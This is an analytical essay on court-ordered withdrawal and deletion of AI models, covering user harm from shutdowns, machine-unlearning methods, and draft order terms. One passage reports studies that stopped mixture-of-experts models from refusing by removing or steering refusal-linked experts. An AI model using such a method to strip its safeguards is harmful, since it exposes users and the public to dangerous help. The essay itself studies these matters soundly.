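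The Italian and Chinese studies don't compare the safeguards of the old and new services, so they can't show whether people forced to switch become less safe. Answering that for the DeepSeek bans would require knowing how many people moved to a competitor with safeguards and how many moved to copies of DeepSeek's own weights. Download counts wouldn't be enough, because one copy may serve thousands of people or none. For the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5, it would require knowing how many users each rival gained and how often each rival refused the same dangerous requests.

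### When the model is the danger

People who depend on a harmful chatbot may miss it badly, so distress at losing one does not prove that it was good for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considered the attachment to GPT-4o a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Do and colleagues cite a long-running experiment that linked heavier chatbot use with more loneliness and dependence, though other studies found that companions relieved loneliness.

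The timing of the measurements also favours keeping a model. Do and colleagues stopped counting after 14 days, so their study would capture any suffering in the first two weeks but miss any benefit in later years.

The Italian regulator had good reason to act against Replika. It later fined Luka and concluded that the violations it had alleged in February 2023 had occurred, according to *AI*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board. De Freitas and colleagues mention reports that the app had let minors reach sexual content. Protecting those children justified an intervention, even though Luka's response distressed adults in other countries.

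Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, shows how a company can withdraw access from one group of users. In October 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and under heavy legal and regulatory pressure, it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat by late November. Before the ban, it limited them to two hours a day. Do and colleagues report that some users later found the loss very distressing. But adults kept the service, and the weeks of notice gave young users and their families some time to prepare.

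A bereaved family that sues a developer might seek money, warnings, age limits or the withdrawal of the model. Withdrawal makes most sense if the dangerous behaviour appears in ordinary conversations and the developer can't reliably prevent it. If the danger is mostly to children, a working age limit would protect them without affecting other users. A court that accepts that people depend on the model should expect some of them to need help if it is withdrawn. That is a reason to order a careful withdrawal rather than leave a dangerous model running.

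### Handing users over

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) argues that no platform has deliberately designed an ending for its AI companions. Some companies have at least provided parts of one. When Inflection turned to business customers, it let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations. Embodied, which made Moxie, a companion robot for children, released software meant to preserve the robot's basic functions after the company closed.

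The arrangements below assume either a ninety-day deadline, as in the FTC's Everalbum order, or an order with immediate effect.

| | Ninety days | Immediate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announce the date in the first week and repeat it | Explain the shutdown on screen and say when the next news will come |
| Fallback | Let users try it alongside the old model for a month | Offer a model that has already passed its tests |
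| Users' data | Open exports at once and keep records readable after the shutdown | Keep records readable, if the order allows |
| Vulnerable users | Tell families and clinicians first; allow a farewell | Show crisis contacts and staff a support line for at least two weeks |
| Critical services | Move each customer and test the new arrangement | Request a short exemption on the first day and switch to manual procedures |

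A withdrawal notice should tell users what will end, when and why. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's sense of loss, especially if they were strongly attached. The notice should also be honest about whether the withdrawal is final because, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot*, users who think a change is reversible can get trapped in repeated attempts to fix it. A developer that is appealing against an order should give the date of the next decision and not promise that the model will be back. China's rules require advance notice of a closure where possible but set no minimum period, so a company could comply by giving very little notice.

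The developer should test the fallback model on what people used the old model for. For the medical chatbot, that means questions about doses and interactions as well as general medical knowledge. The developer should also present the fallback as a different model. Users who expect the same companion will notice the difference. After moving, one person on RedNote said the replacement "felt like someone different".

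**Data export.** An export should include conversations, saved memories and the instructions that define a character, in a format that ordinary software can read. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) notes that the industry has no standard for moving a companion between services. Even a complete export may not satisfy everyone, because some of the RedNote users found that a new system stored their history but did not use it in conversation. The developer should also warn users that uploading intimate conversations to a new service gives another company a copy. If the order requires deleting those conversations, the developer should ask the authority whether users may first copy their own.

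**Support for vulnerable users.** A developer can often identify vulnerable users from the product's purpose, without searching through private conversations. Withdrawing a robot for young children or a therapy chatbot, for example, plainly requires extra care. Do and colleagues found no reliable difference for events that affected vulnerable groups, but they had few such events to study. After Replika's change, Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. A developer should provide these links itself before the model is withdrawn, and have people available to answer messages.

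**Exemptions for critical services.** A hospital or a team defending a power grid may need to keep using a withdrawn model for longer than the public. The developer should name each customer, the task, the people with access and the date the exemption ends, and should monitor the model until then. The American government took a similar approach in June 2026 when it let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. An exemption should not restore the behaviour that made the model dangerous. If a medical chatbot recommends fatal doses, a hospital should lose that function first. Customers should also prepare for a withdrawal. Steptoe and the Pentagon's Emil Michael both warn against relying on a single model, and a hospital also needs staff who can do the work without one.

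## Preparing a model so that data can be removed later

Like its customers, a developer can prepare for an order. It can keep good records and train the model so that some of the data can be removed later. Most of this has to happen before or during training, because engineers can rarely add these measures to a finished model.

### Records of what went where

An order about data usually names a source, and the developer then has to find every file and model that came from it. Engineers can look these up if the developer keeps an up-to-date register, but otherwise they have to reconstruct the list from old code and colleagues' memories before the deadline.

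| What to record | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|
| Owner, licence or consent, and expiry date of each source | Whether the order covers the data |
| Every copy, including cleaned, translated and AI-written versions | What the developer must delete |
| The training stage and steps in which each model used the source | Which saved state of the model predates the data |
| Classifiers, test sets and later models that used the source or a model's answers | How far the order reaches |
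| Outsiders who hold the data or the weights | Whom the developer must notify |

The fourth row is the easiest to neglect. In the earlier example of a chatbot fine-tuned on conversations that its developer had no right to use, the register should link the conversations to both the chatbot and the suicide-risk classifier. It should also link the chatbot to the smaller model trained on its answers. If another classifier has no link to the conversations, the register can show that, which may be the only way to keep that classifier in use.

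### Sharded training

Sharded training limits how much of a system any one document can affect. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known version, SISA, in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). The letters stand for its four features:

1. **Sharded.** The developer divides the training data into shards and puts each document in exactly one.
2. **Isolated.** It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models never exchange updates.
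3. **Sliced.** Within a shard, the model trains on one slice of the data, then on two, and so on. The developer saves the weights before adding each new slice.
4. **Aggregated.** When a question arrives, every model responds, and a program combines the responses, for example by majority vote.

To delete a document, the developer finds its shard and slice, loads the weights saved before that slice, and trains from there without the document. The other models never trained on it, so they can stay as they are, and the result is exact unlearning.

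The cost depends on how many shards contain something to delete. With S shards, a randomly placed document misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, and k documents all miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)ᵏ. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ)

| Documents to delete, spread at random | Shards to retrain, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 19.9 |

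Slicing helps less. Suppose a shard has ten slices and each stage takes time in proportion to its data, so the stages last 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units, 55 in total. Deleting a document from the last slice requires repeating 10 units of training, and deleting one from the first requires repeating all 55. The average across the ten slices is 38.5 units, or 70% of the shard's training.

The basic procedure assigns data to shards and slices at random because it assumes no knowledge of who will ask for deletion, as *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) explains. Developers often have some idea, though, and *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) points out that retraining takes less computation if they know in advance how likely deletion is for different groups. If a developer keeps one publisher's articles in a single shard, removing all of them requires retraining only that shard.

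In the invented example with a 90-day deadline, a million disputed articles were spread evenly through pretraining. Random sharding would not have helped, because all 20 shards would have contained some of them. If the articles had all been in one shard, pretraining would have taken about 2 days instead of 42. The whole plan would have taken 62 days instead of 102, if the other steps took as long as before.

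Keeping an owner's files together in one shard can still leave traces of them in others. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that other items in the dataset may still reveal information about a deleted one. For example, a fan's blog post in another shard might contain a song's lyrics, so the developer should search for copies before assigning data to shards.

### What sharding costs in quality

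Each model in a sharded system learns from a fraction of the data. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA stays accurate on simple tasks but needs to be combined with other methods, such as transfer learning, on complex ones. In transfer learning, every shard's model starts from a shared model that has already learned general skills. The shared model needs clean data, since a deletion from its data would affect every shard. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) adds that training the models in isolation and the way their answers are combined can both make the system worse at handling new cases.

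Combining answers is especially awkward for a chatbot. SISA's majority vote suits classification, so *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) introduced other rules for tasks such as generating data. Two language models rarely write the same sentence, so a program would have to average their probabilities for each next word. If each of the 20 models were as large as the original, every answer would also take 20 times as much computing.

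Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, give a rough measure of how much performance is lost by training models separately. They trained language models on different subjects, starting from one public model, and averaged their next-word probabilities. The combination scored 43.4 on a set of standard tests. A single model trained on all the subjects scored 46.3 with about the same training compute and 51.5 with twice as much. Models trained on fully isolated shards would probably do worse than the combination because they would lack its strong common start. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls SISA's overhead prohibitive for large language models.

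A safety classifier is a more promising use for sharding. It is much smaller than a chatbot, and it chooses between a few categories, so models trained on different shards can decide by majority vote. If an order removed one data owner's examples and only one of 20 models had trained on them, the other 19 could keep voting while the developer retrained it. The developer would have to check beforehand that 19 models still catch enough dangerous requests.

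### Replaying the training run

A developer can also train one ordinary model and record the process in enough detail to repeat it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system in which the training program writes a 32-byte record for each small batch of examples. The record includes the random seed, the step number and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. A separate list identifies the examples in order. The developer periodically saves the weights and the optimiser state, the running averages that the program uses to calculate updates.

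After a deletion request, the program loads the last state saved before any of the deleted examples appeared and repeats the training from there. It skips the deleted examples and keeps the original positions, seeds and step sizes for all the others. The replay does not need the deleted text, so the developer can erase it from the training store first.

Abdullah X tested this on three models, with about 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights. Each time, the replay produced the same weights and optimiser state, bit for bit, as a separate reference run in which the deleted examples had no effect. For the largest model, the deletion request covered 1,013 of 20,256 examples. The records and the list took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for one saved state.

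The saving in time was tiny. The largest model's replay took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run, because one of the deleted examples came almost at the start. If m deleted examples lie at random positions, the earliest is on average 1/(m + 1) of the way through, so the developer must repeat about

m / (m + 1)

of the run. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20.

Removing data takes less computation if the data that might have to be removed is placed near the end of training. When the request covered 1% of the smallest model's examples, all late in the run, the replay repeated 41% of the steps. But late placement may make memorisation more likely, since the models in *Hubble* had not memorised text from early in pretraining. Under the Munich court's reasoning, more memorisation could increase the chance of an order.

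The tests covered additional training of existing models on a single chip, not pretraining. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, which add up their results in an order that can vary. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order changes the last digits, and later steps can magnify the difference. Nobody has shown that this system gives exact results on more than one chip.

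Reinforcement learning would be harder to replay, even on one chip, because the model generates the answers it trains on. The developer could reuse the logged answers, but then the new model would learn from text the old one wrote, and with newly generated answers the run would no longer be an exact replay. Much safety training uses reinforcement learning, so the developer may have to replay the earlier stages and then repeat the safety training in the ordinary way.

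Replay gives an auditor evidence that approximate unlearning can't, because the auditor can repeat the calculation and compare a digital fingerprint of the result. A match shows that the developer followed the procedure, but a copy could still survive in a backup. The list of examples also needs protection, since an identifier may contain a person's name. Abdullah X suggests using coded identifiers that only the holder of a key can link to people.

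### Parts that a data owner can withdraw

FlexOlmo lets data owners train parts of a language model themselves and withdraw them later. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain several parallel networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

Shi and colleagues began with a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner copies the public expert and trains the copy on its own data, while the public expert and the layers that all experts share stay frozen. The owner hands over the trained expert and a short list of numbers that determines when the router uses it. To withdraw the data, the developer deletes both. The owner's data never changed the frozen parts, so none of its influence remains there.

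The researchers simulated seven data owners, whose data covered subjects such as news, code and mathematics. The combined model scored 52.4 on average, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but barely changed on unrelated tasks. The full model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion at a time, so it takes more computing power to run than the public model.

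An optional step complicates withdrawal. To improve the router, the researchers trained it further on public documents that resembled each owner's data. They chose these documents with a classifier trained partly on the owner's data, so a lawyer could argue that the improved router also came "in part" from that data. The model scored 51.3 without this step, about one point lower, so a developer that wants clean withdrawals could skip it.

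The public model is a bigger weakness. Every expert began as a copy of it and was trained to work alongside it, so an order against the public data would affect the whole system. That data consists of ordinary web pages, and copyright owners are likely to dispute their use.

Withdrawing an expert also does not stop anyone who has already downloaded it from trying to extract its training data. When Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 mathematics documents, they recovered 0.7% from the combined model, 1.6% from a model trained on the mathematics data, and 0.1% from a public model never trained on that data.

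### Parameters set aside for one subject

Other researchers confine a model's knowledge of a subject to certain weights, which a developer can later delete. They usually aim to remove dangerous knowledge, but a developer could try the same method on a data owner's works.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved some of the weights for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights. The researchers switched those weights off while the model trained on other labelled articles, so that it would not come to depend on them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Relearning biology then took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as for a model trained on strictly filtered data. It took only 13 million for a model that had unlearned biology with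 RMU, which scrambles internal representations. Reserving weights slowed the learning of everything else by 6%.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, trained models of up to 5 billion weights with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module gave nearly the same result as training without that subject, and one training run replaced five. The method also removed more knowledge than filtering did when labels were incomplete. With only half the data labelled, the model without its module did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as one 85% of the way through, because the unlabelled documents had passed the filter.

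Neither method is exact in practice. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment on real data, half of the batches about a special subject also changed the shared weights. This makes the model better at the subject while the module is in place, but some of the data's influence remains after the module is removed. That may be acceptable if the goal is to make a dangerous skill hard to recover, but not if an order covers anything derived from the data.

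Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, give each repeated passage its own set of neurons to hold the memorised wording, while the rest of the network learns general lessons from the passage. The method is designed to keep these general lessons when the neurons are switched off. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, switching them off closed more than half of the gap between the model's error on repeated passages and on new ones. This suits a complaint like GEMA's about memorised lyrics, though a model that still holds part of the wording might infringe. It would not satisfy the FTC's deletion formula, because the general lessons remain. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes another approximate method, which stores information about individual examples in a separate memory and deletes an example by removing its key.

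*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method that a developer can apply to a finished mixture-of-experts model. REX adds new experts, trains them on the dangerous subject while the old experts train on general text, and then removes the new ones. In a Qwen model with 35 billion weights, removing the experts lowered accuracy on questions about biological threats from 83.2% to only 62.9%. Applying RMU, an unlearning method, lowered it further to 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, accuracy rose to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% when RMU was used alone. The result was weaker for another model, Intern-S2, where accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.0%.

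| Work | Largest model | What the developer can remove | What may stay behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 37 billion weights | One owner's dataset | Traces in the router, if the developer tuned it |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | A subject | Whatever unlabelled documents taught the other weights |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | A subject | Whatever the subject taught the shared weights |
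| Ghosal and colleagues | 1.7 billion | Memorised passages | General lessons, and part of the memorised wording |
| Jin and colleagues | 35 billion | A subject, from a finished model | Knowledge in the old experts and shared layers |

### Whether refusals survive a removal

It appears that no one has published an experiment that removes a data owner's part from a safety-trained chatbot and compares the chatbot's refusals before and after. Shi and colleagues removed the news expert and measured the model's abilities. Jin and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge, general ability and how well the model followed instructions. Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether later training, such as instruction tuning, would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules.

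Removing a data owner's expert could weaken a model's safety if that expert happens to contribute to refusals. *SafeStart* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers stopped a mixture-of-experts model from refusing by removing or steering a few experts, though they deliberately chose experts linked to refusal. *SafeStart* also reports that using fewer experts to save time makes a model less safe.

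The closest evidence comes from Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They extended a 7-billion-weight model with separately trained experts, one of them for safety, and measured safety with five sets of tests.

| Experts added to the original model | Safety score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.3 |
| Mathematics | 69.5 |
| Mathematics and code | 72.4 |
| Mathematics, code and tool use | 74.9 |
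| Mathematics, code, tool use and safety | 94.0 |

The last two rows suggest that an order against the safety expert's data would lower the score by about 19 points. Adding the mathematics expert had raised the score by about 18 points, but much of that gain probably came from general training data that the researchers mixed in. At an earlier stage of training, the mathematics expert scored 72.7 with that data and 43.2 without it. Replacing an expert with an older version made little difference, giving a score of 92.9 for the mathematics expert and 94.3 for the code expert. These results are encouraging for a developer that keeps its safety training in a separate expert, although they come from replacing experts rather than removing them.

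Removing the mathematics expert would not remove all influence of its data. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also changed the layers that all the experts share, and the researchers averaged each expert's version of those layers. To remove the rest, a developer would have to repeat the averaging without the mathematics version and retrain the router, which might change the model's refusals.

Before release, a developer can remove each withdrawable part in turn and run its refusal tests to see how the removal affects refusals. With seven parts, it would test eight versions, including the complete model. At 3,000 short automated questions per version, that is 24,000 questions, which a computer can handle quickly. Testing every combination would require 128 versions, so the developer should test the combinations it is most likely to need, such as the removal of all news publishers' data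 at once.

### Training only on licensed or public-domain data

A developer can avoid many later removals by training only on text that it has permission to use or that nobody owns. The Common Pile, which the research group EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, contains about eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. Two 7-billion-weight models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama models of that size, which were trained with similar amounts of computation. But those Llama models date from 2023, and leading developers now train on many times more text than the Common Pile models used.

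The FlexOlmo experiment shows how much a model's abilities can depend on specialised sources. With the seven extra datasets, the mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the code score from 1.1 to 17.2, although part of the gain came from extra training and a larger model. A developer limited to licensed text should therefore spend its licensing budget first on subjects that free text covers badly.

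Permission to use training data reduces the risk of an order but does not eliminate it. A licence can expire, or whoever granted it may not have owned the work. CommonCanvas was trained on licensed data but can still draw Mickey Mouse. Public-domain court records may contain personal data. Licensed data would not have prevented the export order against Fable 5, because that order concerned the model's users.

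### A readiness list

1. **A register that works.** Once a year, pick a source at random and ask an engineer who did not build the register to list every model, classifier and test set that depends on it. Record how long this takes and what the engineer missed.

2. **Saved checkpoints.** Save the weights and optimiser state just before each source that might be disputed enters training. At 12 bytes per weight, a state of a model with 100 billion weights takes 1.2 terabytes, which is cheap compared with retraining. States saved after the source entered may fall under the same order as the finished model.

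3. **Sources grouped by owner.** Keep each owner's works together in a shard, a module or a short stretch of training, and search the rest of the data for copies.

4. **Safety data kept separate.** Write refusal examples and train classifiers without using contested data or the answers of models trained on it. The developer can then reuse them for a replacement model. Store the test questions separately too, since some orders cover any work product.

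5. **A tested fallback with different origins.** An older model trained on the same disputed articles could fall under the same order. The fallback should come from other data, have current safety tests and have enough computing capacity reserved for it.

6. **A rehearsal on a small model.** Remove one source by the planned method, then measure the time, the loss of ability and the change in refusals. Repeat this whenever the training method changes.

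A developer that can't do all six should start with the register and the separate safety data. Both are useful whichever removal method it later chooses, and neither makes the model less capable.

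## Deciding whether to order deletion and drafting the order

Preparation gives a developer more ways to comply, but a judge or regulator still has to choose among them. When Wilf-Townsend surveyed American law in 2025, no court had ruled on model deletion and no statute set out when it was appropriate. He therefore builds a test from the ordinary law of injunctions. A court asks whether the claimant has suffered irreparable harm, whether money would be enough to compensate for it, which side would suffer more from the court's decision, and what would serve the public. Safety matters mainly to the last two questions.

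### What deletion achieves that a fine does not

The strongest reason to order a model's deletion is that it ends continuing harm. Even after the training files are deleted, the model may still reproduce a private record or predict a stranger's sexual orientation, and a developer that has paid a one-time fine still has good reason to keep using the model.

Ordering a company to delete its model also deters violations. Companies usually take data to build something with it, so a company that loses the files but keeps the model has kept most of the gain. It can even use the old model to help train the next one. A deletion order also spares the regulator from having to set a fine so high that the company would rather delete the model. Such a fine is possible in principle, but it is hard to put a price on lost privacy or to know what sum would deter a company whose main business depends on the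 violation.

Roberts (2026), in *Disgorgement & Destruction*, thinks the *New York Times* case against OpenAI is ideal for testing bold remedies based on the defendant's gain, because the alleged harm is so hard to measure. One precedent is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a memoir without the clearance his contract required. The government could not prove damage without risking the exposure of secrets, so the Supreme Court awarded it his royalties instead of damages. However, the Court confined the remedy to money attributable to the breach. A court cannot divide a model's weights the way it can divide royalties, and Roberts recognises that lawful and unlawful learning may be mixed in one model.

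### The "no bad bytes" objection

Wilf-Townsend's objection starts from this problem of attribution. Suppose it had been unlawful to train GPT-4 on Shakespeare. The complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, and OpenAI reportedly trained the model on 13 trillion, so Shakespeare made up about 0.000009% of the data. Without the plays, GPT-4 would have written software and translated documents just as well. The FTC's older formula, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule, would still require OpenAI to destroy the model, and would require the same if the unlawful data were a single 500-word blog post.

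The rule would also distort settlements. Anyone with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and demand a settlement unrelated to the injury. A regulator might hold back, but a private claimant has little reason to. Some advocates welcome the severity because fines have failed to restrain large technology companies. Wilf-Townsend accepts that a penalty may exceed the harm when many offenders escape detection, but thinks the two should still be somewhat related.

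His test begins with a rough estimate of how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is usually proportionate. Facebook users' data probably supplied most of the value of Cambridge Analytica's tools, but one novel contributes very little to a general chatbot. Fine-tuning makes the estimate harder, because a few thousand expert answers can turn a general model into a product that people will pay for.

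Kaminski objects in a Jotwell review that this step brings back the valuation problems that deletion was supposed to avoid. That is a fair criticism of the test in close cases, but in extreme ones, such as a single novel in a general chatbot's training data, a judge can reach the right answer without a precise figure.

If the unlawful data supplied only a little of the value, the court then considers how culpable the developer was. The FTC alleged that Amazon repeatedly discovered over several years that it had not deleted location data that customers had asked it to delete, and each time failed to fix the problem. A record like that can justify an order that would otherwise be too harsh. A developer that bought a dataset with credible assurances about its origin deserves more leniency.

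Wilf-Townsend uses land disputes as an analogy for the balance of hardships. If a builder unknowingly puts a wall slightly over a neighbour's boundary, and demolition would cost far more than the intrusion does, courts usually leave the wall standing and award money. They are much less lenient if the builder knew or if the costs are closer. A model may resemble the innocent builder's wall if it learned from a little unlawful data and barely affects the claimant, but not if it keeps disclosing the claimant's medical history. The analogy can also mislead when there are many claimants, because a million bloggers' combined losses may be significant even though one blogger's loss is trivial beside a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

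Effects on third parties can weigh for or against deletion, which may protect people who never sued or break software that a hospital depends on. Developers may also invoke national security. According to *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (Shimel, 2026), the Justice Department filed a statement in the OpenAI litigation on September 1, 2026, that linked access to training material with military strength and competition with China. The filing concerns whether training is lawful, but a developer that lost on that point could reuse the argument against deletion. Shimel, who runs a publishing company, replies that if the country needs his property, it can pay for it. That is also a good answer at the remedy stage, because the public's need for a model is a reason to keep it running but doesn't affect whether its developer should keep the money.

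Finally, the court should consider narrower orders, such as filtering, unlearning or further fine-tuning. Wilf-Townsend also suggests a compulsory licence, under which the developer pays for each infringing output. The court could set the fee above the normal price so that the developer would look for its own ways to produce fewer. But somebody would have to count the outputs and decide whether a text that is 80% identical to the original should trigger the fee. If a narrower order would be too difficult to supervise, deletion may be better because it is easier to enforce.

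### Matching the remedy to the harm

Christina Lee distinguishes unlawful training data from harmful use, and a court needs to ask different questions in each case. According to the Jotwell review, a product recall depends on a pattern of dangerous defects and requires no proof of wrongdoing. A court dealing with a dangerous model therefore doesn't need to estimate what each dataset contributed. Recalls range from a warning label or a small repair to a halt in production and refunds. For a model, the equivalents might range from a notice to users, through a new classifier, to withdrawal.

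Lee also objects that deletion often harms the wrong company. Suppose a data broker lies about having consent and sells people's records to a developer. An order to delete the model trained on them would ruin the developer and its customers, while the broker would keep the money from the sale. Lee still accepts drastic orders for egregious offences or very great dangers. Frazier and Lee (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss alternatives that include training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular examples contributed to an answer. If it became reliable enough, a court could use it to divide payments among data owners.

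Defenders of deletion have moved some way towards this position. Jevan Hutson, who co-wrote one of the leading arguments for the remedy in 2024, accepted in *Forget Me Not?* (2026), written with Whitney and Conrad, that an order should be proportionate to the harm. But the three insist that filters and trained refusals do not count as deletion, and they warn that companies may become careless with data if they expect to unlearn it later. They propose that an order require the developer to remove the data from the model if feasible, and otherwise to delete the model. Whether a developer kept its model would then depend on whether it had prepared for removal.

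This is a sensible incentive, but the word "feasible" is too loose, because a developer can always run some approximate method and announce that it has finished. Hutson and colleagues would guard against this by naming the permitted techniques and testing the model before and after. The tests are essential, but naming techniques is riskier, because Yu and colleagues got very different results from the same technique when they changed only the sequence of a model's training. A deletion order should therefore specify the required result and let the engineers choose the method.

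### When a developer pleads safety

A developer may argue that the public would be less safe without its well-tested model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot gives harmful answers to 0.1% of dangerous requests. After deletion, 60% of those requests go to the developer's older model, which fails on 0.2% of them. Another 30% go to a competitor that fails on 0.5%, and 10% go to an open-weight model that fails on 20%. The overall failure rate becomes

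0.6 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.27%

This is about 23 times the original rate, and nearly all of the increase comes from the open-weight model. If only 1% of requests went to that model and the competitor received the other 9%, the rate would be about 0.5%. So the judge should ask where the developer got its estimate of 10%. People determined to obtain harmful answers could already have used the open-weight model, so the deletion would not cause them to use it. The calculation also counts all harmful answers equally, although a more capable model can give more dangerous help.

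The plea that a model is too important to delete is open to abuse, because it gets stronger as more people depend on the model. A company could build a product on stolen data, spread it quickly through hospitals and schools, and then make this plea in court. The best protection is to let safety affect the timetable and form of an order, but not whether the developer pays. If the model stays in service for the public's benefit, the developer can pay the resulting profit into court each month, which removes the financial reason to delay.

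The developer holds most of the evidence, so it should have to prove its claims.

| What the developer claims | What the court should require |
|---|---|
| Deletion would destroy safeguards | A list of the safeguards, with the reason each one cannot move to another model |
| Users would switch to something worse | Identical tests of the old model, the fallback and the main competitors, plus records of where users went during past outages |
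| The replacement needs more time | A dated plan, the tests still to run and proof of reserved computing capacity |
| Customers need the model for critical work | Statements from those customers that name the task and explain how they would manage without the model |
| Nobody could have prepared | The developer's data register and the results of any rehearsal |

An independent expert should run the comparative tests with questions the developer has not seen. The court should give more weight to results from before the dispute than to results the developer produced for the hearing. If the developer offers only general warnings, the court should disregard the plea.

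### Deletion and other duties

An order to delete can conflict with a duty to preserve evidence. On May 13, 2025, in the *New York Times* litigation, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erased deleted conversations within 30 days, but now it had to store private conversations that users thought they had removed, because of a lawsuit in which those users had no part. The order exempted some business customers. OpenAI tried to get it overturned that June and failed.

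OpenAI's duty to save new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The company still had to keep the logs it had already saved and those from certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. Wang later ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A court that expects to need only a sample should consider ordering one at the start, since this protects far more people's privacy than saving everything.

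Deleting data too early also causes trouble. In 2022 OpenAI deleted two datasets of books, and its reasons later became an issue in court. Wang held that OpenAI had waived the confidentiality of some legal advice, partly because the authors suing it alleged wilful infringement. *Deletion Is Not Infringement*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, objects that destroying copies is the opposite of making them. That is true, but the deletion may also have destroyed evidence. The *Bartz* settlement dealt with the conflict between deleting data and preserving evidence by requiring the pirated books to be destroyed, subject to any legal duties to preserve them.

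Deleting a model can also harm research. Researchers who want to know when a fault first appeared, for example, need to run the same test on several generations of models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the value of old models for research and the possibility that models have interests of their own. A voluntary promise can't override a court order, but it gives the court a reason to ask whether letting the company store the model but not use it would protect the claimant well enough.

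Safety classifiers raise a different problem because they need to stay in use. In the earlier example of a suicide-risk classifier built on unlawfully used conversations, immediate deletion could leave users unprotected, but an unlimited exemption would reward the violation. A court could let the developer use the classifier only to detect suicide risk until a lawfully trained replacement detects as many cases, and set a final date in case that never happens. In the meantime, the developer should not sell the classifier or use it to train other products. The people whose conversations were used may still object, so the court should hear from them before granting the exemption.

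### Terms for an order

A court can refuse an order because the terms the claimant proposes are vague. In March 2025 a California judge refused music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic. Li's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* identifies unclear scope as one reason. The terms below are for a case about training data, except for the last clause, which covers dangerous models. The periods run from the date of the order and would need adjusting to the size of the model.

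1. **Scope.** This order covers the works in Schedule A and every model the developer trained on them. It also covers models that the developer built from the weights of such a model or trained to imitate one. It does not cover test questions, test results or incident records, unless they reproduce the works. Within 14 days the developer must list the models and everyone who holds a copy. Schedule B names any safety classifier the developer may keep using, for what purpose and until when.

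2. **Filtering and payment.** From day 35 the developer must block answers that reproduce fifteen or more consecutive words of the works, or a close variant. It may keep an encoded copy of the works for this purpose only. It must pay a monthly sum into court until it withdraws the models.

3. **Deadlines.** The developer must file a plan by day 30, finish training a replacement by day 150, finish testing it by day 210 and end public access to the old models by day 240. If it misses a deadline, it must move users to a tested fallback within 14 days. The court may extend the deadlines by at most 60 days in total, and only on safety evidence that the examiner has checked.

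4. **Result.** The developer must train the replacement without the works. It may use another method only if the examiner cannot distinguish the result from comparison models trained without them.

5. **Sealed copy.** An independent custodian must keep one encrypted copy of each old model and of the disputed files, disconnected from any network. The court may allow access for evidence, an appeal, checks on the replacement or safety research. Nobody may use the copy to serve customers or train another model. Once the custodian confirms that it is complete, and after day 240, the developer must destroy its other copies. The custodian must destroy the sealed copy two years after the last appeal, unless the court decides otherwise.

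6. **Independent checking.** The court appoints an examiner, and the developer pays. The examiner may inspect the weights, chooses the test questions and reports on both the removal of the works and the model's safeguards.

7. **Stay.** If either side appeals, nobody may destroy a model until a judge has ruled on a stay. The filter and the payments continue.

8. **Immediate danger.** If the court finds that a model gives substantially more help with serious harm than people can readily get elsewhere, the developer must end all access within six hours. The court must give its reasons, state what would allow the model to return and hold a full hearing within seven days. An appeal does not restore access.

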